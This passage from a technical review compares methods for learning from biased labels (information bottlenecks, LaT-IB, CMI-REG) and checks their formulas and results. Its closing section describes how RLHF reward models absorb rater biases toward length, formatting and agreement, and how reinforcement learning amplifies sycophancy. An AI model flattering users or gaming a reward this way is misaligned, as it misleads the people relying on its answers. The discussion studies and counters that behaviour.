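| Variational bottleneck | 86.1% | 73.8% | 53.3% | 76.3% |
| ELR+, then bottleneck | 92.7% | 86.7% | 61.1% | 85.9% |
| ProMix, then bottleneck | 92.4% | 91.2% | 63.9% | 85.5% |
| LaT-IB | 94.2% | 88.0% | 63.6% | 88.5% |

LaT-IB does much better than the ordinary bottleneck throughout. Some of the improvement probably comes from other parts of the system, because the image version also uses data augmentation and two techniques for correcting class imbalance in the predictions. The ablation removes whole training phases, so it does not isolate the effect of the objective.

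On the "worst" labels, cleaning with ProMix first gives 91.2%, about three points more than LaT-IB. It also wins on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise, by 1.3 points at 50% symmetric noise and 3.0 points at 40% asymmetric noise. This is awkward for a theorem in the paper that is supposed to show that cleaning first is inferior. The theorem says that the two-stage model's predictions differ from the one-stage model's with probability at least

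(H(y′|x) − 1) / log₂(K − 1),

where y′ is the cleaned label and K the number of classes. If the cleaning step is a fixed function of the input, as the paper's notation suggests, H(y′|x) is zero and the bound is negative, so it rules nothing out. The theorem also concerns disagreement between the two models, and it simply assumes that the one-stage model cleans as well as the first stage of the other.

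Huang and colleagues report that training a bottleneck on ELR+'s cleaned labels is often less accurate than using ELR+ alone. This suggests that the bottleneck stage lowers accuracy, and that cleaning methods without a bottleneck would be stronger competitors than those in the table.

LaT-IB also trained faster, taking about 5 hours compared with 14.5 for ProMix and the bottleneck. It was more accurate on images with small changes designed to cause mistakes, scoring 64.4% to ProMix's 52.9% on the "worst" labels under the mildest attack. In that comparison, the researchers attacked both stages of the two-stage methods.

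None of these experiments uses a sensitive attribute or a fairness measure. LaT-IB might reduce group-linked errors, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Scores that mean the same in every group

CMI-REG was designed for label bias. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi aim for group sufficiency, which requires that the ideal label be independent of the group once the model's score f(x) is known:

P(y*|f(x),a) = P(y*|f(x)).

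If 70% of the disadvantaged applicants with a particular score are truly qualified, then 70% of the privileged applicants with that score should be too. The sufficiency gap is the average difference between a group's true rate at a given score and the rate for everyone with that score.

Group sufficiency does not require equal rates of positive predictions. A model that returned y* exactly would satisfy it even if the groups had different true rates, in which case ΔDP would be above zero. But group sufficiency is weak in some respects, because a score that ranks everyone backwards can satisfy it, and so can a constant score if the groups have equal true rates.

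A model trained on biased labels can meet this condition for the recorded labels but fail it for the ideal ones. In the running example, if half the applicants with a given score in each group are recorded as qualified, the transition matrices imply that 83% of the disadvantaged ones are truly qualified (0.5/0.6), compared with 17% of the privileged ones ((0.5 − 0.4)/0.6). An auditor with only the recorded labels would find that the score means the same in both groups.

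Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi prove the general result for label flips that depend only on the group and the ideal label, with invertible transition matrices. They write in their abstract that fairness on biased labels "necessarily" gives unequal calibration on the ideal ones, but their theorem allows exceptions. For instance, if the recorded labels were biased against one group and accurate for the other, the two groups would still have the same ideal label rate at any score where nobody is recorded as qualified.

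Their formula for the exact size of the gap contains an error. It uses the pooled transition matrix to convert pooled recorded rates into true rates at every score, but this conversion is not generally valid when the mix of groups changes with the score. Suppose 90% of the applicants with the score in the example above are disadvantaged. The true pooled rate is then 77%, but the pooled matrix gives 50%. The formula therefore gives a gap of 33 percentage points for disadvantaged applicants, while the real gap is 7. The broader conclusion still holds because it depends only on the separate group matrices.

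### Inverting the flips

To make the gap trainable, Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi bound it using conditional mutual information:

gap ≤ (√2/K) · √I(y*;a|f(x)),

with the information in nats and K the number of classes. At the score above, with equal numbers from each group, the gap is 0.333 and the bound is 0.348. Reducing the mutual information therefore forces the gap down.

The regulariser CMI-REG adds an estimate of this information to an ordinary training loss. It uses the identity

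I(y*;a|f(x)) = H(y*|f(x)) − H(y*|f(x),a).

Two small networks predict the ideal label from the score, and one of them also takes the group as input. If knowing the group improves the prediction, the score means different things in different groups, and the penalty is positive. The model needs the group only during training.

Both entropies depend on ideal labels, which nobody has. The method gets around this by multiplying each example's possible losses by the inverse of its group's transition matrix. Suppose one of the networks gives a disadvantaged applicant an 80% chance of being qualified. Its loss should be 0.32 bits if the applicant is qualified and 2.32 bits if not. With "unqualified" first, the group's matrix and its inverse are

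T = [1, 0; 0.4, 0.6] and T⁻¹ = [1, 0; −0.67, 1.67],

with a semicolon between rows. If the record lists the applicant as unqualified, the corrected loss is 2.32 bits. If it lists the applicant as qualified, the corrected loss is

−0.67 × 2.32 + 1.67 × 0.32 = −1.01 bits.

A truly qualified applicant has a 40% chance of the first result and a 60% chance of the second, so the average loss is 0.32 bits, the same as with the ideal label. A truly unqualified applicant is always listed as unqualified, so the loss is always the correct 2.32 bits.

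The correction is right on average but not for individual people, and it becomes less stable as the flip rate rises. At a flip rate of 75%, the corrected loss for an applicant listed as qualified would be −5.68 bits. Small batches can therefore produce impossible entropies, which the method clips to the allowed range. The correction also depends on accurate rates. If the true flip rate is 40% but the user enters 20%, the average corrected loss for a qualified applicant is 0.82 bits rather than 0.32.

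An alternative called SUF-REG penalises the formula for the gap directly. CMI-REG had the smallest gap in seven of the eight main combinations of dataset and artificial noise, and SUF-REG had the smallest in the other. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi suggest that this is because CMI-REG is easier to optimise. The error in the formula could be another reason, because SUF-REG uses the pooled matrix and CMI-REG does not.

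### Known and estimated flip rates

They tested the regularisers on eight datasets, four with artificial label flips and four with real labelling errors, and combined them with up to seven base losses. The artificial flips affected only one group, at a rate of 75% in most tests. Asymmetric flips turned positive labels negative in two-class data, while uniform flips affected every class.

The next table shows some of the results. Each pair gives the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks people (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), followed by the sufficiency gap, both computed with the true test labels. The forward correction is a base loss that passes predictions through a transition matrix before comparing them with the recorded labels.

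| Dataset and flips | Base loss | Matrices | Without CMI-REG | With CMI-REG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, 75% asymmetric | Cross-entropy | Known | 0.899, 0.029 | 0.903, 0.016 |
| Census income, 75% asymmetric | Forward correction | Known | 0.801, 0.038 | 0.802, 0.019 |
| Census income, 75% asymmetric | Peer loss | Known | 0.730, 0.030 | 0.686, 0.054 |
| Adult, 60% uniform | Forward correction | Known | 0.799, 0.080 | 0.866, 0.040 |
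| Adult, 60% uniform | Forward correction | Estimated | 0.686, 0.098 | 0.833, 0.053 |
| Adult, 80% uniform | Forward correction | Known | 0.473, 0.090 | 0.889, 0.021 |
| Adult, 80% uniform | Forward correction | Estimated | 0.469, 0.089 | 0.500, 0.093 |

When the matrices are known, CMI-REG usually narrows the gap with little or no loss in ranking performance. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi's headline reduction of up to 7.2% matches a fall from 0.100 to 0.028 on Adult with 75% uniform flips. With two classes, that means three quarters of the women's labels were wrong. Knowing the flip rate is unusually valuable here because it shows that reversing the labels would make them more accurate.

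The estimated matrices come from Confident Learning, which uses a classifier's confident predictions to estimate how often labels are wrong. Parikh and colleagues use the same technique to diagnose label bias in image segmentation. On Adult, the estimates are good enough for CMI-REG to help at a 60% flip rate, but not at 80%, where the model ranks people no better than chance.

The hardest test used estimated matrices and model selection on the biased labels, so no stage used clean labels. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi say the regularisers still consistently reduced the gap. That is broadly true of CMI-REG on Adult and LSAC, a bar exam dataset, when the flips were asymmetric. But on the census income and crime datasets, CMI-REG widened the gap for 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and base loss. An estimate computed from the record alone cannot be right in general, because a biased record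 can be identical to an accurate one.

A model can have a small gap and still predict poorly. On LSAC with known matrices and asymmetric flips, a CMI-REG model had the smallest gap of any method, 0.050, but its AUROC was 0.257, meaning it tended to rank people who would fail above people who would pass. Another CMI-REG model had a wider gap of 0.072 but a much higher AUROC of 0.708.

Ordinary training on datasets with real labelling errors (online comments, clothing photographs and a version of CIFAR-10N) already produced gaps below 0.01, so the regulariser had little to correct. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi conclude that these datasets contain very little label bias. The gaps were larger on the student exam data that *ProbLog4Fairness* also used. There, CMI-REG reduced the gap from 0.078 to 0.051 with one base loss but only from 0.050 to 0.047 with cross-entropy, a change well within the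 variation between runs. Training on the real exam results also gave a gap of 0.050.

### What each method must be given

The methods differ most in what they require besides biased labels.

| Method | What training needs | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Nothing more | The network does not learn the errors |
| 2022 and 2023 objectives | Group membership | The ideal label is nearly independent of the group |
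| Masked features | Clean held-out labels | Errors depend on less useful features |
| LaT-IB | A rule for picking clean examples | Correct labels are easier to predict than wrong ones |
| CMI-REG | Group membership and each group's transition matrix | The matrices are right, and flips depend only on group and ideal label |

CMI-REG is the only one of these methods that can handle both a biased record of similar groups and an accurate record of different ones, because the user supplies the flip rates, as in *ProbLog4Fairness*. Someone therefore has to find those rates first. Even accurate average rates would leave the estimate biased if errors depend on more than the group and the ideal label, as the missed heart attacks in Edinburgh did.

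Other methods, such as Jiang and Nachum's, do not need flip rates because they aim for equal positive rates across groups. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on graph-based label correction, describes another such method, Fair-OBNC, which changes the training labels themselves to bring the groups' positive rates closer together.

One sample of re-examined labels could be used to set the strength of the masking, check whether LaT-IB's clean examples are equally clean in every group, and estimate the flip rates for CMI-REG.

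## How the weights change accuracy and fairness

Both objectives have several weights that the user must set. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested different values on Adult with gender as the sensitive attribute, using a flip rate of 45% in the 2022 paper and 40% in the 2023 paper. All of these tests used clean test labels, which someone working with a biased record would not have.

### The 2023 sweep

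The 2023 tests varied β, the weight on predicting the observed label from the sensitive code, while holding γ at 0.5 and κ at 1.

| β | Accuracy | ΔDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 78.7% | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 79.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 80.8% | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 80.9% | 0.19 |

A gain of 2.2 points is small, but it is enough to change which method ranks first. CORES2 scored 79.4% at the same flip rate, so the learned label is ahead only when β is 0.5 or more. The paper's main result for the learned label, 80.9% with a ΔDP of 0.19, matches the most accurate row. The 2.2-point gain is also smaller than the unexplained 2.9-point difference between the paper's ablation and its main results.

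A larger β should put more of the group-linked part of ỹ into s, so that the independence penalty keeps it out of z. But Zhang and colleagues (2023) also varied κ and found no clear effect on accuracy or fairness. If β affected ŷ through the independence penalty, changing κ should have mattered, unless every value they tried was already large enough. The other possible connection is through encoder layers that the two codes share. Zhang and colleagues explain the effect differently, saying that a larger β puts more weight on correcting ŷ for people who suffered discrimination, but no term in the 2023 loss applies specifically to those people.

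In theory, too large a β should move information about qualification from z into s, leaving less from which to infer ŷ. Accuracy levels off between β = 0.5 and β = 0.7 but does not fall, so the sweep may have stopped too early to show a drop. Changing γ reportedly made little difference either.

### The 2022 sweeps

Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried all 16 combinations of β and ξ, with each set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. They then varied η from 0.2 to 1, holding β at 0.5 and ξ at 0.1, and varied λ separately.

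| Weight increased | Accuracy | ΔDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ξ, on predicting ỹ from ŷ | Falls | Rises |
| β, on predicting ỹ from s | Rises | Falls |
| η, on recovering the group from s | Rises | Falls |
| λ, on compressing the input | No clear change | No clear change |

The weight ξ rewards ŷ for agreeing with the biased label ỹ. No other term in the trained loss contains ŷ, so for a given z the best ŷ is the same at every positive ξ. Changing ξ therefore affects ŷ only through z, by changing how strongly training pulls z towards whatever predicts ỹ, including the group.

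In the running example with 45% flips, the ideal label shares 0.23 bits with ỹ, while the discriminatory label that is positive only for qualified privileged applicants shares 0.31. The ideal label scores better only if the independence penalty outweighs this difference, which requires κ to be above about 0.26ξ. At 40% flips, κ only has to exceed about 0.11ξ, and at 30% the ideal label scores better even without the penalty. The sweep therefore tested ξ in the setting where raising it is most likely to favor the discriminatory label.

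A larger β can help in the same way as in 2023, and can also act through the example weights, because a sensitive code that predicts ỹ more confidently makes the weights more extreme. Increasing η makes s a more complete record of group membership, which the independence penalty requires, and may also keep s from encoding too much information about qualification. Accuracy improves along with fairness because the test labels do not contain the artificial bias.

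The weak effect of λ is unsurprising, because the total weight on compression is 1 + λ, and even the largest permitted λ only doubles that weight compared with λ = 0.

Across the two papers, the weights on rewards (β, ξ and η) changed the results, while the weights on penalties (λ, γ and κ) had little effect. This fits poorly with the theory, which relies on penalties to keep ŷ from copying ỹ.

### When compression destroys the label

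The penalty γI(ŷ;z) should have a large effect once γ is large enough. In the running example, the ideal label scores worse than a constant when γ exceeds 0.28. A noisier version of the ideal label can still score better than the constant up to γ = (1 − ρ)², which is 0.36 at a flip rate of 40%.

To see why, suppose z carries qualification and nothing else. Someone who knows an applicant's ŷ can give a probability (1 + c)/2 that the applicant is qualified, where c is zero if ŷ is uninformative and ±1 if it is conclusive. Pooled over the two groups, the record flips each kind of label with probability ρ/2, so the probability of a positive record is (1 + (1 − ρ)c)/2. Half the applicants are qualified and half have positive records, which gives

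I(ŷ;z) = E[f(c)] and I(ŷ;ỹ) = E[f((1 − ρ)c)],

where f(c) is 1 bit minus the entropy of a two-way split with probability (1 + c)/2. As a series,

f(c) = (c²/2 + c⁴/12 + c⁶/30 + …) / ln 2.

Replacing c with (1 − ρ)c multiplies the first term by (1 − ρ)² and shrinks every later term by more. Therefore

I(ŷ;ỹ) ≤ (1 − ρ)² I(ŷ;z).

A constant label scores zero, and other labels can score higher only if γ is less than (1 − ρ)². For any such γ, a very faint label, meaning one with a small c, scores above zero because the first term dominates.

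The next table shows the best label at several values of γ, with a flip rate of 40%.

| γ | Chance that the best ŷ matches qualification | Score of the best ŷ | Score of the ideal label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Nearly 100% | 0.178 bits | 0.178 bits |
| 0.20 | 98% | 0.083 bits | 0.078 bits |
| 0.30 | 87% | 0.015 bits | −0.022 bits |
| 0.35 | 67% | 0.0005 bits | −0.072 bits |
| 0.40 | 50% | 0 bits | −0.122 bits |

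These percentages are for a label drawn at random from the model's probabilities. A user who instead takes the more probable label for each applicant would still decide correctly about everyone at γ = 0.35, but would have no basis for choosing a label at γ = 0.36. A sweep over γ below the threshold could therefore easily show no effect on accuracy.

### Collapse in trained networks

Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, study this kind of collapse for the original bottleneck. Their weight multiplies the prediction term, so it corresponds to 1/γ. They derive a formula for labels with random flips whose rates depend only on the true class. If two classes are equally common and each label flips with probability ρ/2, it guarantees that something is learned when

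1/γ > 1/(1 − ρ)².

This agrees with the running example. Their formula gives only a sufficient condition for learning, but the inequality above shows that in this example the condition is also necessary.

In a test of the theory, variational bottlenecks were trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 after 20% of the labels were flipped. The networks learned nothing when 1/γ was below 3.25, and their accuracy rose sharply above that value. The formula predicts the change at a 1/γ of 2.78, so the networks collapsed at a γ of about 0.31 rather than 0.36. One likely reason is limited capacity, since a network that cannot fully separate the digits is in effect working with noisier data. Consistent with this, smaller networks needed a larger 1/γ. With very noisy labels, the change came at a 1/γ of around 500, so a γ of 0.002 was enough to stop the networks from learning the label.

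LaT-IB shows that a model can collapse at a compression weight far below the theoretical threshold. The ordinary variational bottleneck collapsed on CIFAR-10 at a weight of 0.01 with 50% symmetric noise, while the formula by Wu and colleagues gives a threshold of at least 0.25 for that kind of noise. A loose KL bound is the most likely reason for the difference. Huang and colleagues' own model tolerated more compression, but a large weight could still dominate training and make it collapse, and the model did better as they reduced the weight.

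### Why a γ of 0.5 might not collapse

Zhang and colleagues (2023) set γ to 0.5, which exceeds the running example's threshold whenever the flip rate is over 29%. Yet their learned labels did not collapse, and on Adult they were about six percentage points more accurate than a constant label.

z may have leaked information about the group. If z carries both qualification and group in the running example, the threshold is at least 0.52 under a more general condition by Wu and colleagues. Between 0.36 and 0.52, only labels that use the group beat a constant. Just below 0.52, such a label would lean strongly towards "qualified" for qualified privileged applicants but only slightly for qualified disadvantaged ones, so compression would have removed the fair label and kept a biased one.

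The same calculation with Adult's group sizes and income rates gives a threshold of about 0.46 if z reveals only the original income label, and at least 0.56 if it also reveals gender. A γ of 0.5 lies between the two. Real features predict income imperfectly, which lowers both thresholds, so this explanation may not be enough.

Memorisation could also raise the threshold. If z identifies individual people in the training data, it predicts their recorded labels better than it would predict labels for new people. Training may also have stopped before reaching the best solution, or the code may scale the terms differently from the formula in the paper.

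Loose variational bounds would not explain it, because they overstate the penalty and understate the reward, which makes collapse more likely. Treating ŷ as a Gaussian code rather than a class, as the model diagram suggests, would not explain it either, because the inequality holds for any kind of ŷ.

The synthetic dataset is the hardest case to explain. Its groups are nearly equal in size, like those in the running example, and its classes overlap, which should lower the threshold. It has only two features, which leaves little room for memorisation. Yet the learned label reached 85.7% accuracy at a flip rate of 40%. Running the published code with a range of γ values and recording I(ŷ;z) would show whether the penalty has any effect.

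### When the input determines the label

The threshold rises as labels become more predictable. Wu and colleagues prove that it is exactly 1 if the label is a fixed function of the input. They distinguish this from a problem Kolchinsky and colleagues described in 2019, where changing the weight does not produce a gradual trade-off between compression and prediction for such labels.

Suppose an employer requires 60 marks from one group and 70 from the other, and z reveals both marks and group. The recorded label ỹ is then a fixed function of z. Every bit that ŷ shares with ỹ adds 1 bit of reward and at least γ bits of penalty. The best ŷ is therefore an exact copy of ỹ for every γ below 1 and a constant for every γ above 1, so a sweep over γ would find no intermediate solutions.

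This is a problem for correcting label bias, because discrimination can follow a consistent rule. The employer's two pass marks leave no randomness for compression to remove, so once z has leaked, no value of γ makes the label fairer without destroying it.

Squaring the penalty would restore the intermediate solutions. A label that shares r bits with ỹ and takes nothing else from z would then score r − γr², which is highest at r = 1/(2γ). The weight γ would then control how much of ỹ the label copies, but not whether the copied part comes from qualification or from the group.

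### Choosing weights without clean labels

Zhang and colleagues (2022) advise a larger β when more labels are unreliable. In their main experiments, they set β to 0.1 at flip rates below 30% and 0.5 at rates of 35% or more, and kept the other weights they list unchanged. Someone with a real record would not know the flip rate. A rule based only on the record would give the same β for a biased record and an accurate one that looks identical, so it could not be right for both.

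The usual way to choose a weight is to train several models and keep the one that does best on held-out labels. This works if the held-out labels contain only random errors. When 20% of labels flip at random, a model's agreement with the record is

0.2 + 0.6 × its true accuracy,

so the model that appears best really is best, given enough data.

Label bias breaks this relation because some mistakes now match the recorded labels. In the version of the running example with a test, accepting everyone who passed matches 68% of the recorded labels, while accepting every privileged applicant and rejecting every disadvantaged one matches 70%. Validation on these labels would therefore select the second rule, even if the first is far more accurate. It would also tend to favour a large ξ, since that weight rewards agreement with ỹ. Biased labels can still reveal a complete collapse, because a constant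 label matches only half of them.

Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi compared four ways of choosing settings. The first two selected the model with the lowest Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and labels), one with clean validation labels and the other with biased ones. The third used a theoretical criterion, selecting the model with the smallest sufficiency gap according to their formula, which they applied to biased labels and known transition matrices. The fourth used default settings.

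The next table averages their results for CMI-REG over four datasets, two kinds of artificial flips and seven base losses. The last column covers Adult with 75% uniform flips. Each pair gives the AUROC, then the sufficiency gap, both measured on clean test labels.

| How the settings were chosen | All datasets | Adult, 75% uniform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean validation labels | 0.696, 0.062 | 0.836, 0.053 |
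| Biased validation labels | 0.630, 0.066 | 0.684, 0.091 |
| Theoretical criterion | 0.611, 0.065 | 0.706, 0.067 |
| Default settings | 0.647, 0.075 | 0.640, 0.095 |

Clean labels mainly helped models rank people correctly, and made much less difference to the average gap. Models tuned on biased labels ranked people slightly worse on average than untuned ones, but results varied so much between base losses that this difference may be due to chance. The theoretical criterion kept the gap small but made ranking worse. This is unsurprising because a score that contains little information about anyone can have a small gap. The criterion is also affected by the error in the paper's formula.

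Someone who knows the transition matrices could do better than the theoretical criterion. CMI-REG already uses the inverses of these matrices to correct its loss on biased labels. Applying the same correction to the Brier score on biased validation labels would give an unbiased estimate of the score on clean labels. The comparison did not include this option. Like the corrected loss, the estimate would be sensitive to high flip rates and wrong matrices.

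### Tracing the frontier

A user can compare the best available trade-offs instead of choosing one weight in advance. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) does this for separation, which requires predictions to be independent of the group among people with the same true label. For binary predictions, separation is the same as equalised odds. The frontier gives the highest possible utility, I(ŷ;y), at each level of separation violation, I(ŷ;a|y).

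Xu proves that this frontier is concave if predictions may be random. This is because a coin toss can choose between two predictors. If its result counts as part of the prediction, both utility and violation are weighted averages of the two predictors' values, so every point on the straight line between them is achievable. Because the frontier is concave, each further equal reduction in violation lowers utility by at least as much as the last.

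The loss of utility from enforcing fairness varies greatly between datasets. On Bank, a standard fairness benchmark, eliminating the fairness violation entirely removed nearly all the utility, while allowing a tiny violation recovered most of it. On Adult and Compas, utility fell much more gradually. A weight that works well on one dataset may therefore be a poor choice on another. Xu reduces one source of this variation by dividing the prediction loss and the fairness penalty by the sizes of their gradients, so that neither dominates just because of its scale.

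However, a frontier drawn with recorded labels can be misleading when those labels are biased. In the running example, a perfect copy of the recorded label ỹ would have a utility of 1 bit and no violation, the best possible result, while the ideal label y* would appear to have a utility of 0.28 bits and a violation of 0.12. Measured against ideal labels, y* has no violation and the copy has a violation of 0.24 bits. Xu treats the recorded labels as true, so applying this method to biased labels would require either some ideal labels or a correction based on flip rates.

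### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Xu's frontier is defined by a limit on violation, and a user can also train a model under such a limit. For instance, training could maximise how well the model predicts ỹ while requiring I(ŷ;a) to stay below 0.1 bits. A simple way to enforce the limit is to increase the penalty weight when the measured value is above it and reduce the weight when the value is below.

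A limit on I(ŷ;z) is easier to interpret than a weight. In the running example, the κ needed to reject the discriminatory label depends on both ξ and the flip rate, but that label always shares 0.31 bits with the group, so a limit of 0.1 bits excludes it at every flip rate. Checking the limit requires only predictions and group membership, so biased labels do not distort the result. A limit would also avoid the collapse caused by a large γ, because the objective would not penalize ŷ for using information within the limit.

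The user still has to choose the limit. Requiring ΔDP below 0.05 on Adult would rule out the original labels, so that limit makes sense only if the ideal label is something other than people's actual income.

### Re-examining a few labels

A small sample of ideal labels can settle some of these choices. In the example with the test, if the record is biased, re-examining 20 randomly chosen applicants would identify the better of the two rules about 98% of the time, because the rules differ so much in true accuracy.

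Fine-tuning β requires far more re-examined labels. The lowest and highest accuracies in the 2023 sweep over β differ by 2.2 points. If the two models with those accuracies disagreed about a tenth of all people, a difference of that size would reach twice its standard error with about 800 re-examined labels. Only people about whom the models disagree can affect the comparison, so re-examining a random sample of about 80 of them would be enough.

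CMI-REG does not show how well such small samples work, because its clean validation sets contained a fifth of each dataset, which is thousands of people in the Adult dataset. The re-examination also has to be free of the original bias. The Edinburgh cardiologists had a more sensitive test, but asking the same managers to reconsider their hiring decisions might just reproduce ỹ.

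## The same method applied to human preference labels

Hiring managers are not the only people whose judgements become training labels. Developers of chatbots ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and train a reward model on their choices. A reward model gives any answer a numerical score. If the two answers in a pair score r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

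1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Here, the ideal label y* is the better answer, and the observed label ỹ is the answer the rater chose. The two can differ systematically because raters also tend to favour answers that are longer, use lists and bold text, or agree with the user. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) treat these distortions as label bias in *From Constitutions to Control*.

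Reinforcement learning can make a small bias in the scores much larger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies this for sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the idealised version of RLHF, the best language model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/c) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and c is the weight on staying close to the original model. If the original model agrees with a false belief half the time, and agreement raises the score by one undeserved point, the trained model agrees 73% of the time with c = 1 and 95% with c = 1/3. A model that originally agreed 1% of the time would reach 2.7% with c = 1. In the paper's experiments, rewards often favoured agreement. The paper proposes subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing answers to keep sycophancy at its original level, which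 in this example is one point.

### What carries over from fair classification

Suppose the better answer in a pair is the longer one half the time, and raters always choose it when it is longer but only 60% of the time when it is shorter. If we put each pair in random order, this is the same as the running example, with "qualified" meaning that the first answer is better and "privileged" meaning that it is longer. The earlier figures all still apply, so raters choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs.

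Random order also guarantees equal groups and errors that mirror each other, the two conditions under which hiding the group worked in hiring. But a reward model takes the answers as input, so we can't hide the length of the answers from it.

Human preference labels also have the problem that two different worlds can produce identical data. If raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time, they may be biased toward length, or the longer answer may really be better in 70% of pairs and the raters may never make a mistake.

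Unlike the earlier method, the methods below have no separate variable for the ideal label and no decoder that turns it into the observed one. They fit the raters' choices directly and try to remove a bias named in advance. That bias is a measurable property of the answer, and researchers can often edit it without changing the rest of the answer. The labels are also used to get new answers from a language model that are meant to score well, a use the hiring labels in the earlier experiments did not have.

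### From general compression to a named bias

InfoRM, a 2024 method tested on models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, applies the information bottleneck to reward models by compressing their internal representation. Compression alone has the same weakness here as in hiring, because response length helps predict the raters' choices and so counts as relevant information.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, by Li, Cheng and colleagues, penalises the named bias directly. Their method, DIR, maximises

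I(ŷ;x) − τ I(ŷ;b).

Here x is the prompt with both answers, ŷ is the model's predicted preference, and b is the bias attribute, such as whether the first answer is longer. The weight τ is λ in the paper. The attribute itself appears in the penalty, so unlike the 2022 and 2023 objectives, this one has no sensitive code that might miss some of the relevant information.

The Barber–Agakov bound turns the first term into the ordinary ranking loss. This loss compares predictions with the raters' choices, so it bounds the information that the difference in scores shares with ỹ, and the term serves the same purpose as I(ŷ;ỹ) in the 2023 objective. The paper instead describes this as maximising the information that the predicted preference shares with the text.

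For the second term, the data processing inequality gives

I(ŷ;b) ≤ I(h;b),

where h holds the model's last internal representations of the two answers, from which it computes their scores. In practice, DIR uses the difference between the two representations. A small classifier learns to predict b from h, and CLUB turns its predictions into an estimate of I(h;b), which is an upper bound only if the classifier is good enough.

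As is usual with CLUB, DIR alternates between the two networks, updating the classifier on each batch and then the reward model, using the ranking loss and the CLUB penalty for the latter. The classifier's learning rate starts 500 times higher than the reward model's, which helps it adapt as the reward model changes. Training a reward model this way took 67 minutes, compared with 50 for an ordinary one.

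The penalty has the wrong sign in both the published formulas and the printed algorithm. Li and colleagues define the debiasing loss as minus the CLUB estimate and then minimise it, which would reward the model for revealing which answer is longer. The sign is probably a misprint, since the correlation between score and length fell as they raised τ. Their published code should show which sign they used.

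Two related methods use mutual information differently. *GUARD* uses an adversary to reduce the information that reward scores share with sensitive categories, much as in fair classification. *DARM* (2026) rewards dependence between the score and the prompt once the answer is known, so that the model cannot rely only on features of the answer. It does this without targeting a specific bias.

### The order of the answers

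In the theory behind DIR, the two answers can come in any order. In the experiments, however, Li and colleagues define b as whether the preferred answer is longer than the rejected one and subtract the representations in the same order, which changes what the penalty measures. The next table shows the smallest possible penalty, before multiplying by τ, for three reward models in the example above. Each model uses the same margin for every pair.

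| What the reward model prefers | Random order | Preferred answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the longer answer | 1 bit | 0.88 bits |
| Whatever the rater chose | 0.12 bits | 0 bits |
| Always the better answer | 0 bits | 0.12 bits |

When the two answers are in random order, the penalty pushes the model to prefer the longer one half the time, like demographic parity. When the preferred answer comes first, the penalty pushes the model to agree with raters equally often whether they chose the longer or the shorter answer. This is equalised odds, measured against the recorded labels. The ideal ranking doesn't satisfy it, because it matches every choice of a shorter answer but only 71% of choices of a longer one.

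Both versions strongly discourage a model from relying on length alone. But the first favours the ideal ranking when raters are biased, and the second favours it when raters are accurate and longer answers really are better more often. The first version applies if the code shuffles the pairs before computing b.

### Results on length, agreement and formatting

To test DIR on length bias, Li and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on about 80,000 pairs. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the correlation between score and length was 0.533 for an ordinary model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods compared. Length still accounted for 22% of the variance in DIR's scores, compared with 28% for the ordinary model.

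The training data did not favour longer answers on average. Including the prompt, preferred answers averaged about 623 tokens (words or parts of words) and rejected ones 707. Even so, Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary training is prone to picking up a preference for length. The correlation does not control for quality, so some of the longer answers in RM-Bench may have deserved their higher scores.

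They then used each reward model to train a language model. DIR raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 62.8 to 66.2, while the next best method reached 63.9 and InfoRM stayed at 62.8. About three quarters of DIR's gain over the original model came from one benchmark, TriviaQA, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9. Several other reward models also raised that score to around 50. On a test of open-ended answers, DIR's language model averaged 679 tokens per answer, compared with 754 for the original, and an AI judge preferred its answers 54.3% of the time.

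For sycophancy, the team inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into one answer in some training pairs. To test the reward models, they added the phrase to the worse answer in each pair. The next table shows accuracy before and after they added it, for models trained with the phrase in 80% of pairs.

| Where the phrase appeared in training | Ordinary model | InfoRM | DIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
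| 70% in preferred answers | 86.4%, 79.7% | 86.4%, 84.0% | 87.2%, 86.2% |
| 50% in preferred answers | 86.3%, 85.3% | 86.3%, 87.5% | 86.2%, 90.3% |
| 30% in preferred answers | 82.3%, 90.7% | 89.5%, 91.9% | 88.0%, 92.2% |

DIR does best in the first row, where the labels favour the phrase. A model that ignored the phrase would have the same accuracy before and after it was added, and a rise means that the model penalises answers containing it. The paper, however, counts higher accuracy after adding the phrase as better in every row. Judged by how little accuracy changed, InfoRM did better than DIR in the last two rows. When the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, DIR's accuracy rose by 4.1 points, so DIR seems to have introduced a bias against the phrase. A stock phrase is also a much simpler target than agreement with a user's false belief.

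The formatting test used 71,600 pairs, plus some false examples in which a formatted answer was labeled better than the same answer in plain text. Although only about 2% of the data was false, the ordinary model scored bold text higher in 89.0% of test pairs and lists higher in 92.5%. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Deleting the false examples did about as well (49.0% and 52.5%) but lowered scores on RewardBench, another test of reward models. DIR lowered one RewardBench score from 98.3 to 93.0 and raised the other three by 6.5 to 8.7 points.

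### Changing the penalty weight

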